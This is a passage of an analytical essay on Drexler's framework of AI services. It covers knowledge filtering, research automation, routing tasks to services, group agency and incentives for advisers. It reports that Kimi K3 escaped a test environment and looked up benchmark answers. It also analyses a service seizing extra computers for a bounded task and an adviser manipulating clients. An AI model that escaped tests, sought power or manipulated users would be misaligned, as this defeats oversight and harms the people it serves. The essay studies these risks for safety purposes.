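| Knowledge metering | Select and record the information that goes in | The subjects a component has information about |
| Model distillation | Rebuild the component in a smaller form that still does the task | The total amount of information it holds |
| Checkpoint and restart | Return it to a saved state between tasks | What it carries from one task to the next |
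| Focused curricula | Teach each copy one speciality | The range of tasks it does well |
| Specialist composition | Combine narrow components for complex jobs | How broad any single component has to be |
| Optimisation as a constraint | Penalise wasted resources and side effects in training | The capacity left over for anything else |

A system that restarts after every task and forgets it cannot build on its own discoveries. In the engineering system Drexler sketched in 2015, a separate curator stores successful designs in a catalogue. The design components can start each job afresh and still look up earlier solutions, so the accumulated learning is limited to engineering designs.

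Unlike the other controls, composition adds capability. Drexler warned in 2015 that the techniques could not ensure safety by themselves, because people could combine narrow specialists into a system with effectively unlimited abilities.

Optimisation is on the list because Drexler argues in chapter 8 that it can limit a system, depending on what developers optimise for, although writers on AI risk usually treat strong optimisation as a source of danger. Optimising for one purpose sacrifices others, which is why a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers. In AI, this requires a task with limits in time, space and scope, and a training score that penalises resource use and unintended effects. A system under enough pressure to translate with little computation would have none to spare for planning a takeover. Developers can set the penalty for computation far above its market price,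 purely to shape the system.

Drexler calls these conditions natural for AI services, but that has held up poorly as a description of leading models, which developers optimise hard for many tasks at once. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training it jointly on hundreds of domains, a kind of optimisation that rewards breadth, and reports gains in every one. Chapter 8's claim is still reasonable as a design principle, but developers have to choose a narrow task and accept what they lose by it.

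Developers can also monitor a component they do not understand. Drexler suggests training a second network to extract a certain kind of information from the component's internal numbers. Success shows that the information is there, and failure means it is probably absent, unless the component encodes it in a way that evades detection. Developers can also watch which services a system calls on. A system that organises food production needs information about recipes and delivery, but a request about synthesising neurotoxins should trigger a warning.

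These limits assume that the system can't get around them. Carefully controlling the training data does little good if a system can fetch what its developers left out. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, mentions that the previous model, Kimi K3, had escaped a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online.

### Goals take fewer bits than facts

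A learner's compactness is better evidence that it lacks unwanted facts than that it lacks unwanted goals, because a goal can take very few bits. In the invented learner of 1 million bits, an instruction such as "make this number as large as possible" might take 100. A perfect search for the shortest learner would remove those bits if they did nothing useful. But Drexler promises only the most compact system that the initial AI could construct with its resources, and a search that ended 1% above the minimum would leave 10,000 surplus bits, enough to hold the instruction.

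The bits might also be useful. A learner may learn by pursuing something. Drexler's examples of test tasks for a general kernel include strategic planning, so the kernel must at least be able to produce systems that choose means to ends. As with Minsky's thirsty infant, nobody has to install the subgoals, because a compact learner with a simple goal and a general method of planning could work them out once its lessons supplied the facts.

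Drexler conceded part of this in 2015, when he wrote that means-ends reasoning forms a continuum that includes both circuit design and strategic planning. Compactness does not distinguish the two. The approach then depends on keeping the relevant facts from the planner and on limiting its tasks. He later developed the idea of limiting tasks into an argument about bounded goals.

### Leaving facts out of language models

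Nobody has built a learner by Drexler's method, but researchers have tested whether they can keep a chosen body of knowledge out of a language model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed any document with two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main training set.

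The researchers found it hard to measure what a model didn't know. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the four-option multiple-choice test they started from. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the separately scored test, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

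The ignorance was also fairly durable. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, but the models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, generally fail within several hundred steps.

This bears on unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Circuit breaking, one of the best unlearning methods, scrambles the model's internal response to harmful material. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but further training on harmless Wikipedia text undid it. Earlier work by Jain and colleagues suggests this happens because later training often leaves an ability in place and puts a thin wrapper over it.

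Drexler's approach to removal is to build a new compact system instead of editing the old one. The nearest modern equivalent is distillation in its usual machine-learning sense, where a "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of another. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Lee and colleagues also obtained robust suppression by distilling on filtered data. This is a proof of concept, since the students had at most 500 million parameters and were retrained for only 500 steps, but the evidence so far favours building a new system, as Drexler prefers.

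The evidence is less favourable on goals and dispositions. When other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with a harmful request. A model can have such tendencies without any rare knowledge. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and it concerns filtering rather than compactness, but it is consistent with the argument about bits.

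The filtered models could also easily use the missing facts when someone supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with the help of another AI model, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. This is a serious gap in the protection if a model can search the web. It could be an advantage for a component behind a controlled interface, because a provider could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users, a form of knowledge metering much like the one Drexler described.

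### Inferring what was left out

A model cannot work out an unfamiliar language's vocabulary from first principles, but other gaps in its knowledge are easier to fill. Drexler acknowledged in 2015 that with informal knowledge of the world, how much can be inferred "may be extraordinarily hard to judge".

Hacking is a good test of limiting what a model knows, because much of it consists of understanding programs. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Constantin reports that, on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

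The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which left the released model below the 85.7% score that Moonshot measured for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model. But training with the cuts still raised the score by 47.7 points over Kimi K3, compared with 57.2 points without them, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained.

One likely reason is that the model can infer attacks from general programming skill. Someone who understands how a program handles memory is close to seeing how to make it fail, and Moonshot could hardly remove that understanding from a model it sells for coding. The filter may also have missed relevant documents. Finally, Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with further training, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about attacks. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of filtering than training a model from scratch, and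 the three explanations can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

The case for withholding knowledge from a model is strongest for contingent facts and weakest for skills that follow from abilities people want. For example, a model that has not been given the result of a particular influenza experiment can do little better than guess which mutations appeared.

By 2019 Drexler no longer treated ignorance as a general requirement for AI components. He argues in chapter 21 that developers can give a service broad knowledge and still keep its task narrow.

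## How AI services are meant to add up to general intelligence

Most people would consider the ability to take on unplanned tasks essential to general intelligence. An AI component with a narrow task, such as a translation system, lacks this ability even if its knowledge is broad. In 2019, Drexler argued that AI could provide the ability as another service, by developing new AI systems. People develop AI systems by carrying out a series of tasks, and AI can take those tasks over. Once it has taken over enough of them, anyone who needs a new service can have one made.

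In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler (2019) condensed the argument into a few questions and answers. AI systems come from research and development, which is "a bunch of tasks to automate". Automating those tasks leads to recursive technology improvement, which leads to comprehensive AI services. "Comprehensive" is meant to serve the same purpose as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.

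### Automating research task by task

The 2019 report opens with a three-step version of the argument:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research and development that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all of AI research and development.

The reasoning is valid, but Drexler adopts the first step "by hypothesis", so it should persuade only readers who already expect very capable AI, the audience he was writing for. The argument doesn't depend on which tasks are automated first or how quickly, which makes it hard to refute but no help in predicting dates.

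Some of this automation already existed. Drexler cited programs from 2017 that searched by trial and error for better network architectures (the patterns in which layers connect) and for better ways to adjust a network's weights. Others tuned the settings that a researcher chooses before training starts. People still had to define the range of options each program searched, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. But he thought automating even narrow searches could greatly speed up the testing of human ideas.

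If tools take over half the human work in a research project, each remaining hour of human work yields twice as much research. At 90% automation it yields ten times as much, and at 99% a hundred times. This is what Drexler means when he says that automation can raise AI progress per unit of human effort "without obvious bound". Faster research also leads sooner to tools that automate the next tasks, which speeds up research further.

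The same figures show how the process could stall. At 90% automation, the last ten hours of human work limit the pace however fast the tools are. If people spend those hours on the insights that are hardest to automate, automation could stay at 90% for years. Experiments also take computing time, which does not shrink just because people do less of the work.

The three steps also leave open what form the automation takes. One system that learned to do every research task would satisfy them, and so would a thousand separate tools. Drexler's case for services therefore also relies on his description of AI research as a set of loosely coupled tasks, none of which requires universal competence. Designing a chip, devising a training algorithm and writing a benchmark call for different skills, and whoever does one needs to know little about the others. On this view, AI development could produce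 a self-transforming general agent but does not require one.

As in 2015, Drexler assumes that the ability to improve AI will appear before dangerous agency. Developers could apply that ability to ordinary research first, but they may have hardly any time to do so if one model becomes skilled at programming and strategy at the same time.

### Improvement without a self-improving system

Improvement is recursive when the products of a process make the process more productive. In Good's intelligence explosion, a machine designs a better machine, while in Drexler's version the loop can run through many teams and tools. For example, a search program might find a better network architecture, which one team uses to train a programming assistant. Another team uses the assistant to write a faster chip simulator, and the resulting chips let the search program try more architectures. Each of these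 is a stable product made by something else, and none rewrites itself. Drexler writes that there is "no locus of activity" that corresponds to self-improvement.

Whether a system improves itself depends partly on where one draws its boundary. If the system is the whole AI industry, one could say that it does. Drexler concedes in chapter 3 that "self modification" is a natural name for the process if new code automatically replaces the old and it is convenient to regard the process as internal to the system. But he argues that, in practice, developers usually get better results by pooling the experience of many copies of a system and testing each upgrade before releasing it.

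The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah drew the same distinction in a 2019 summary of the report, describing how research services create better building blocks for AI, which then go into better research services. Safety depends on whether anyone tests each new version before it goes into use. If a company let each new version of its development tools replace the last without stopping to test it, it would gain little safety from keeping the tools as separate programs.

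Drexler also argues that a self-improving agent would not be a simpler route to the same result. Such an agent would have to contain everything that automated research and development requires, and combining it all in one agent would not make it simpler. Anyone who assumes a breakthrough that makes the agent possible could assume the same breakthrough for a collection of services.

### Research, development and use

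Drexler divides work on AI into basic research, application development and use. Each has its own product and involves different human decisions.

| Stage | What it produces | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Algorithms, training methods, generic components, research tools | Which results are valuable and where resources should go |
| Application development | A tested system for a particular purpose | What the system is for and whether it works well enough |
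| Use | A translation, a design, a piece of advice | What to ask for and what to do with the result |

One worry is that competing companies will remove humans from research if human involvement slows it down. Drexler answers this in chapter 24 by distinguishing three kinds of involvement. Participation means working inside the research loop, as when a scientist has to approve each experiment. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results, for instance by testing new components in applications. Monitoring means watching the flow of information, the use of computers and the abilities of finished components, so that someone can step in if necessary.

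Human involvement has to delay the loop only when people participate in it. If a program can run an experiment every minute but has to wait an hour for approval each time, approval slows it by a factor of about sixty. A team that reviews the results once a week and redirects the program barely slows it. Applications are different, because developers have to find out what a client wants in order to build it, so human guidance is part of the work.

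Using AI services also provides experience for developing them further. In chapter 16, Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, which Tesla was then producing at about 100,000 a year. If N cars send their data to one development centre, they gather a given amount of experience N times as fast as a single car would, and each car bears 1/N of the training cost. If the centre promptly corrects each new error in all the cars, the chance that a particular car will be the one to encounter that error is at most about 1/N.

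Fast basic research is safe only if its products have little direct effect on the world. That assumption is reasonable for a better training algorithm, but less so for a large language model, which can already write, program and plan before anyone turns it into an application. In his 2023 review of the report, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler writes that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, whereas language models show how one general technology can translate, write code and answer medical questions.

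In Chapter 24, Drexler also leaves open what misbehaviour the monitors should look for and how they should respond. He expects later experience and safety research to settle these questions, but they are a large part of the safety problem for a research process that runs faster than people can follow.

### A service that develops services

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. General intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and for AI that serves clients, each capability is a potential service. General AI can therefore be "an open-ended service" that provides new AI services.

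Suppose a city wants to predict which of its water pipes will burst. Putting together the components that Drexler lists, the work might go as follows:

1. A consulting service interprets the request and asks how costly a false alarm would be.
2. A design service suggests adapting an existing forecasting model.
3. A development service trains the model on the city's repair records.
4. Critics, which are separate AI services, look for districts where the predictions fail.
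5. City engineers decide whether to use the result.
6. A monitoring service compares predictions with actual bursts, and developers use the comparison for an upgrade.

The finished pipe predictor cannot build AI systems, and the services that built it did not need to be able to make its predictions themselves. Drexler argues that no single service needs every competence, as long as the whole collection can add new ones on demand.

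In Chapter 38, Drexler explains why he expects narrow AI services to produce broad ability. Companies already do things that no individual could. Different people can learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering in parallel because these fields have little to do with one another, and someone managing a chemical plant needs only a small part of what each specialist knows. Drexler thinks a single opaque system that did all this work would have to divide the labour in the same way internally, where nobody could see it.

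He also found division of labour inside a neural network. In a translation system that Google researchers described in 2017, a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks, called experts, chosen from several thousand. The experts began with the same structure but specialised during training in different aspects of grammar and meaning. This increased the model's capacity more than a thousandfold with only a minor loss of computing efficiency.

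The experiment is good evidence that specialisation helps, but weaker evidence for AI services, because the experts learned together inside one network and Drexler himself calls their specialities peculiar. In *Comments on CAIS*, a critique written after several conversations with Drexler, Ngo (2019) points out that a service has to perform a specific, known task. Otherwise each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the brain as a collection of services, which would not make it any safer.

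### Task space

A large collection of services needs some way to match each task to a service that can do it. In chapter 39, Drexler pictures the services as tiles that cover a space of tasks. Similar services lie next to each other, a broad service is a large tile, and a gap stands for services nobody has developed yet. The space has many dimensions because tasks differ in many ways, such as the kind of work, the subject, the form of the output, the speed required and how serious a mistake would be.

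Drexler suggests that developers could match tasks to services with joint embeddings. They would train networks to place tasks and services in the same vector space, so that each service lies close to the tasks it does well. They could measure closeness by cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. With a thousand dimensions, two random vectors typically score within a few hundredths of 0, so a high score is very unlikely to arise by chance.

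Three dimensions are enough for an example. Let the coordinates stand for language, images and the planning of movement, although real embeddings rarely have such tidy meanings. The collection has three services:

- A translates text: (1, 0, 0).
- B describes pictures in words: (0.6, 0.8, 0).
- C plans delivery routes: (0, 0, 1).

The system embeds a client's question about a printed chart as (0.8, 0.6, 0). B's score for this question is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. The system embeds another client's request to steer a robot by camera as (0, 0.6, 0.8).

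| Task | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a chart | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0 | B does it |
| Steering by camera | 0 | 0.48 | 0.8 | No service is close enough |

The second result assumes that a service must score at least 0.9. Drexler gives no such figure, but any such system needs some way to recognise a gap. The robot task therefore goes to a service that develops new services. That service might start from C, the nearest existing service, and train it further on camera images. If the new service D is at (0, 0.6, 0.8), it scores 1 on the robot task. It also scores 0.96 on a neighbouring task at (0, 0.8, 0.6), where the best earlier score was 0.64, so filling one gap covers similar tasks too.

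Drexler imagines several layers of development services beneath the ordinary ones. The upper layer consists of metalearning systems, which learn how to learn new tasks. They cover a wider range of tasks than ordinary services but respond more slowly, because they need data and training before a new task can first be performed. Below them are research and development services that can search for new architectures, training algorithms and data sets, which takes longer still. If no service in one layer can handle a task, it passes to the next layer, which is broader and slower.

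Search speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. Drexler cites an algorithm that could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds on one processor. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, used it to match products to customers on a scale of billions.

Making closeness a reliable sign of competence is much harder. Drexler proposes linking tasks and services with records of performance, and arranging the embeddings so that distance predicts how well a service will do. Such records are plentiful for common tasks but missing for new ones, which most need good routing. If the threshold is too low, tasks go to services that do them badly, and if it is too high, clients pay for new services they did not need.

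Drexler says that the picture of task space would remain useful even if another way of matching tasks to services worked better than this one. By 2023 he had moved some distance from this mechanism. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* describes the organisation in chapter 39 as relatively "flat" and says that more stable patterns of delegation correspond better to current developments. A general language model covers much of the task space by itself, and developers then specialise it for particular jobs with prompts and further training. This leaves less work for a router, but the model still provides services in Drexler's sense, because he defines them by what a system does, not how it is built.

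### Translating a text

Language translation is Drexler's simplest example of a complete service. A client supplies text in one language, and a neural network encodes each sentence into an internal representation, decodes that into another language and returns the result. Google researchers extended such a system from one language pair to twelve without increasing its 278 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the quality stayed reasonably close to that of the best single-pair systems.

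Drexler points out that developers conveyed the task of translation through their choice of example texts, measures of quality and limits on computing, without having to define it formally. People make decisions during development, and clients later choose what to translate and what to do with the result, but nobody has to approve each sentence. The systems that design and train machine translators also have bounded tasks.

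Drexler expects developers not to keep different fields of knowledge strictly separate within a translation system. A module that translates chemistry textbooks, for example, would do better if it could use what other modules have learned about mathematics.

Drexler calls it "an open question" how many other tasks can combine broad knowledge with a narrow scope in this way. Translation is a favourable case because the whole input is available at the start and developers can compare the output with human translations.

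### Designing a machine

In Chapter 26, Drexler turns to longer and more complicated work. He sketches a system that helps people design things, from conversation about what they want through to experience with the finished product.

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Speech, sketches, gestures, references to earlier designs | An informal description of the concept |
| Specification | The informal description | Formal objectives, constraints and a general approach |
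| Generate and test | The formal specification | Candidate designs with simulated results and scores |
| Library | Novel designs | Indexed designs for later projects |
| Screening and comparison | Finished proposals | Designs fit for people to build and use |
| Application | A design in use | Experience that informs future designs |

Suppose a health service wants a drone to deliver medicines. In conversation, its staff explain that the drone will visit mountain villages and must not frighten livestock. The specification stage turns this into a payload of at least 2 kilograms, a range of at least 30 kilometres and a limit on noise. The generating component proposes designs, and the testing component simulates and scores them. If none meets all three conditions, the system returns to the conversation stage, where the staff can say whether they would accept a shorter range or a larger drone.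 They then choose among several proposals with different costs and risks, and the health service decides whether to build one.

People therefore decide what they want, which compromises to accept and whether to go ahead. Drexler considers this oversight valuable because the design is meant to satisfy the people who asked for it. AI models that predict human approval could add requirements nobody thought to mention, such as that the drone should not fall on people, and remove designs with unacceptable side effects. He also warns that satisfying clients is not enough, since people sometimes want things that harm them and competing developers may profit from that.

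The system understands the physical world, makes plans and talks to people, the combination of abilities that has most worried writers on AI risk. Drexler replies that no component has the task of improving its own structure or bringing about a preferred state of the whole world. He adds that human engineers organise their work in much the same way, so an agent with the same skills would have to be at least as complicated inside as the system he sketches.

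The comparison with human engineers makes the design credible. It also let Drexler start from a division of labour that engineers had worked out over a long time, whereas a service that takes on an unfamiliar task may have to devise its own.

### Dividing a new task

Task space works best for a task that belongs in one place, such as "translate this letter". A request like "reduce deaths from malaria in this district" combines medicine, logistics, persuasion and budgeting. A system that embedded the whole request as a single vector might find no service near it, or only one that could handle part of it. Something has to break the request into smaller tasks before a router can help.

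Drexler answers that coordination is also a service. High-level services employ narrower ones, and a fully developed collection would include a service that coordinates the others and presents a seamless interface. He argues that developers build complex systems by combining parts they already have, not by dividing up an imaginary system that can do everything. This describes how a company might assemble a product from known components, but it gives no procedure for dividing an unfamiliar task or for checking whether the division left anything out.

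Ngo doubts that many complex tasks divide neatly. He gives the example of writing his own critique, which required him to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise that impression often and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay, and a single service that did both would no longer be very narrow.

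He also argues that combining modules for new tasks would require an overseer that understands the world broadly and can plan and monitor work over long periods. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, and says the dispute would then be about how well a system divided this way could compete with a more unified one. Drexler's design example supports Drexler's view up to a point, since large projects do divide their work. But a human project also has a chief engineer who understands enough of every part to notice when the work has been divided wrongly, and Drexler says little about what would fill that role.

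### Errors and tightly coupled tasks

Even when a task is divided well, the services depend on one another's results. If a project has 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of failure, and any failure spoils the result, the project succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A checker that catches and corrects nine errors out of ten would cut each step's failure rate to 0.1% and raise the project's success rate to about 90%.

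Chapters 38 and 39 do not discuss how errors spread in this way. Elsewhere in the report, Drexler recommends testing components separately and together, adding redundant components, comparing competing proposals and submitting them to independent review. These measures are sensible, but their value depends on how independent the checkers are. If the same language model underlies both a service and its checker, both may make the same mistake, and the calculation above would be far too optimistic.

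Some errors also make later tests misleading. Suppose the drone project's specification gives the range as 30 kilometres when the staff meant 30 kilometres each way. The generating component can then produce an excellent design for the wrong distance, and the design will pass every simulation, however accurate, because the simulations test it against the specification. Someone has to compare the finished proposal with the original purpose, which is a good reason to keep people involved at the end as well as the beginning.

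Tightly coupled tasks cause trouble even when every service works correctly. Suppose one service chooses the drone's motor and another chooses its frame. The table gives invented scores for the complete drone.

| | Existing frame | New frame |
|---|---|---|
| Existing motor | 8 | 5 |
| New motor | 3 | 10 |

The drone project starts with the existing motor and frame, which together score 8. The motor service finds that changing only the motor would lower the score to 3, so it keeps the old one. The frame service finds that changing only the frame would lower the score to 5, so it keeps the old frame. The best drone needs both changes at once, so neither service can find it alone.

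Drexler's generate-and-test stage could solve this case by scoring complete designs, since there are only four. Twenty parts with two options each would give more than a million combinations, and a real machine has far more. A coordinator would need to know which choices interact, which requires some understanding of all the parts.

Drexler expects such interactions to be limited because knowledge and flows of information form natural clusters. He is probably right about organic chemistry and customer relations. He has less support for tasks such as developing a scientific theory or running a company through a crisis, where a discovery in one part can change the purpose of all the others. Developers could give each tightly coupled cluster to one broader service, or let the services exchange information constantly, but either approach makes the system less like a set of separate tools. Drexler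 himself says that radically unsafe agent behaviour might arise unintentionally in tightly coupled research and development components.

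## Why a system of services need not act as one agent

In several chapters of the 2019 report, Drexler argues that a system of AI services need not act as one agent. A system that could divide and coordinate any task would be as capable as the single agent Bostrom worried about, and people might expect it to behave like one too. Drexler writes that informal discussions of AI safety widely assumed that people could, should or even had to treat a system of rational, highly capable agents as one agent. He calls the case for this idea "extraordinarily weak".

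Most of Drexler's arguments show that unified agency is avoidable, but they leave open how often a system of services would come to act as one agent anyway.

### What rational choice requires

Drexler argues that a system whose choices maximise some utility function need not reshape the world to get as much utility as it can. The usual case for expecting agents assumes that it will. That case starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, under which consistent choices maximise some utility function, and adds that a very capable system should avoid inconsistent choices. But a system breaks the theorem's conditions only if its choices fit no utility function, and many systems are too simple for that. A system that never acts satisfies the conditions, as does one that values all outcomes equally. So does a system that acts only once, because it never makes a second choice that could conflict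 with the first.

A translator with fixed weights is a function from one string of text to another. It maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the translation it produces and 0 to every other, but this utility function has nothing to do with the state of the world. More knowledge and better reasoning would improve the translations without changing that. Drexler says the same of models that predict what will happen next, what someone will do, or what an action will lead to. He imagines a car that uses a superintelligent-level model to predict which outcomes people would disapprove of, but still drives to the address its passenger has chosen.

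The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect world-spanning goals, but it doesn't rule them out, since a system plotting to seize power could satisfy the same conditions. A fixed function can also be part of a system that acts. A language model with frozen weights is a function that takes a text and predicts how it continues, but a short program can run the model in a loop, carrying out the actions it proposes and adding the results to the text. The combination may pursue a goal for hours, so judging whether it is an agent requires looking at the loop as well as the model. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Drexler remarked that language models are optimised for a simple prediction task but have "a peculiar relationship to agency".

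### Groups of agents

Even if every service is a rational agent, the group need not be one. Suppose three services rank designs A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the group decides by majority, its preferences are circular, so no utility function can represent them.

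Drexler notes that there is no canonical way to combine the utilities of several agents. Each agent's utility function has an arbitrary zero and scale, so anyone adding two of them must first decide how much of one agent's utility counts as much as a unit of the other's.

He also cites a standard result of game theory, that rational agents can end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than another possible outcome. For example, two services that sell weather forecasts might each earn 3 tokens a day if neither advertises and 2 if both do. If only one advertises, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each service earns more by advertising, whatever the other does, so both advertise and earn 2. A single agent running both services would not advertise either, and would earn 6 tokens a day in total instead of 4.

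An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing. If agents have the same beliefs and can make binding deals, including deals that depend on chance, every Pareto-optimal deal maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. A group that took every opportunity for mutual gain would therefore look from the outside like one agent maximising that sum. Drexler's argument depends on services not bargaining this well at their clients' expense. He wants some services to have opposed tasks, such as proposing an action and criticising it, and points out that clients benefit when these services don't cooperate. Fixed functions cannot negotiate, but more adaptive systems might cooperate deliberately, a danger he discusses separately as collusion.

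Drexler considers it a more fundamental difference that a client can take one service's design to a competing service and ask what is wrong with it. Treating the two services as a single agent assumes a restriction on communication that does not exist. The advantage depends on clients using it, since a client who talks only to the coordinating service is in much the same position as the client of a single agent.

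Some groups do act as agents. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that organisations such as companies can have beliefs and aims that differ from those of their members. Suppose three services review a new product for a company whose policy is to launch only products that are both safe and profitable.

| Reviewer | Safe? | Profitable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
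| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes separately on safety and profit and then applies its policy, it launches the product, although two of the three reviewers would have refused to launch it. The decision comes from the procedure and cannot be inferred from the reviewers' own conclusions.

List and Pettit's view is compatible with Drexler's, since he claims only that groups need not be agents. Their view also suggests that trouble is more likely where a system has a procedure for turning many requests into one policy. A fully automated company would have such a procedure, but a pool of services that answers thousands of unrelated clients does not. Drexler himself warns that autonomous corporations maximising profit without constraint could create enormous risks.

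### Bounded tasks and the uses of power

Drexler uses one of Bostrom's theses to limit the scope of another. If almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, then very high intelligence can serve a goal as small as translating one sentence. Bostrom also argues that agents with a wide range of goals will seek survival and resources, but this argument implicitly applies only to goals that concern the future, and a translator's goal extends no further than the sentence it is translating.

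Drexler argues that nearly all practical work divides into bounded tasks. There are limits on the time and cost of asking users what they want, configuring a system, supplying its resources, monitoring its quality and upgrading it. Developing a service is also a bounded task, even when other AI services do it and further AI services develop those, a regress that Drexler calls "loopy, not infinite". He also thinks goals are easier to specify for bounded tasks. A single agent responsible for everything would need a utility function that motivates all useful tasks and no others, while a translation service needs only a measure of good translation.

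Minsky's chess machine shows that a small goal does not by itself prevent a system from seeking power. The machine cannot use extra computers after the game, but it could use them during the game. Suppose a service has a 95% chance of completing a task worth 100 tokens, and could raise the chance to 99% by taking over some other computers. The takeover would add 4 tokens to the task's expected value. If it would use up more than 4 tokens in time, computing and penalties, the service does better without it. If it would use up only 1 token, the service has a reason to seek power even though its task is bounded.

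A bounded task does cap the reward, so no amount of power could gain this service more than 5 tokens. An agent that wants as much of something as possible can always use more power. Short deadlines also help, because acquiring power takes time. But Drexler counts a two-year research project as a bounded task, as well as a one-second translation, and two years is long enough to acquire power and use it for the task. The safety claim is therefore much stronger for short tasks with tight budgets.

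Bostrom's thesis implies that a superintelligent system could have a bounded goal, but it does not imply that training a system on bounded tasks will give it one.

### Pressures across an economy

Drexler accepts that an economy of AI services would have tropisms towards all the intermediate goals on Bostrom's list. A tropism is a tendency to grow or turn towards something without a plan, as plants do towards light.

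| Bostrom's goal | How it arises among services |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Owners keep software that is valuable and does not disrupt its own operation |
| Unchanged goals | Security services protect software from tampering, but allow upgrades |
| Greater intelligence | Many separate research tasks produce better AI |
| Better technology | Competition drives loosely connected development projects |
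| More resources | Services earn them, or obtain them by theft or fraud |

The world economy already does all of this without having a will. Drexler allows that it may sometimes be useful to think of an economy as having one, but he warns against defending the modest claim that the economy tends to accumulate resources and then relying on the more ambitious claim that it plans like a superintelligent agent. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument. He also finds it circular to argue that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent to gain power, since it would already need to have goals.

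Drexler is right that a system of services need not have intentions, but selection can work without them. If software that attracts funding is more likely to survive, later software will be better at attracting funding, even if nobody planned it. Such a system can also be hard to stop, because a government that tried to switch off a harmful service would meet resistance from its owners and from any hospitals and banks that relied on it. Still, a diffuse system has no planner who could conceal a strategy until the right moment, which removes a large part of Bostrom's scenario.

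### Advice and its acceptance

An oracle only answers questions, but its answers affect the world when people act on them. An oracle that aims at results would therefore have a reason to manipulate its clients into following its advice. In chapter 25, Drexler proposes optimising advice for the result it would have if the client followed it.

Suppose an adviser can recommend X or Y, and the client gains nothing by ignoring the advice.

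| Advice | Value if followed | Chance of being followed | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Y | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |

An adviser that weights each option's value by its chance of acceptance compares 5 with 7.2 and recommends Y, while one that assumes acceptance compares 10 with 8 and recommends X.

The difference matters most when the adviser can influence the client. The first adviser might raise the chance of acceptance to 95%, and its own score to 9.5, by exaggerating the benefits of X. The second adviser scores 10 for X however likely the client is to accept, so it gains nothing from persuasion.

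Drexler argues that an adviser scored on the results of following its advice has no incentive to influence whether clients follow it, because the expected value of an outcome, given an action, does not depend on the probability of the action. This holds only if a client's decision carries no information about how well the advice will work. Suppose an exercise programme is worth 10 to determined clients and 2 to everyone else, and half of the clients are determined. If they all follow it, the average value is 6. If the adviser describes the programme so forbiddingly that only determined clients follow it, the average among those who do is 10. An adviser that learns from the results of followed advice could therefore raise its score by scaring off the clients who would benefit least. To prevent this, developers would have to score what would happen if a particular client followed the advice,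 however likely that client is to follow it. This is harder to learn from records, because they contain no results for the clients who declined.

Advice can also be bad if the adviser ignores altogether whether the client will accept it. A doctor who prescribes the best treatment without asking whether patients can keep to it will not help many of them. Drexler suggests that the adviser offer several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and let the client choose. The adviser could list the difficulty of keeping to an option as one of its drawbacks.

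This removes a motive for manipulation from the adviser but not from its developer. If companies measure success by demand, the most appealing advice will prevail, and Drexler expects that such advice will often be harmful.

### Predicting what people would approve of

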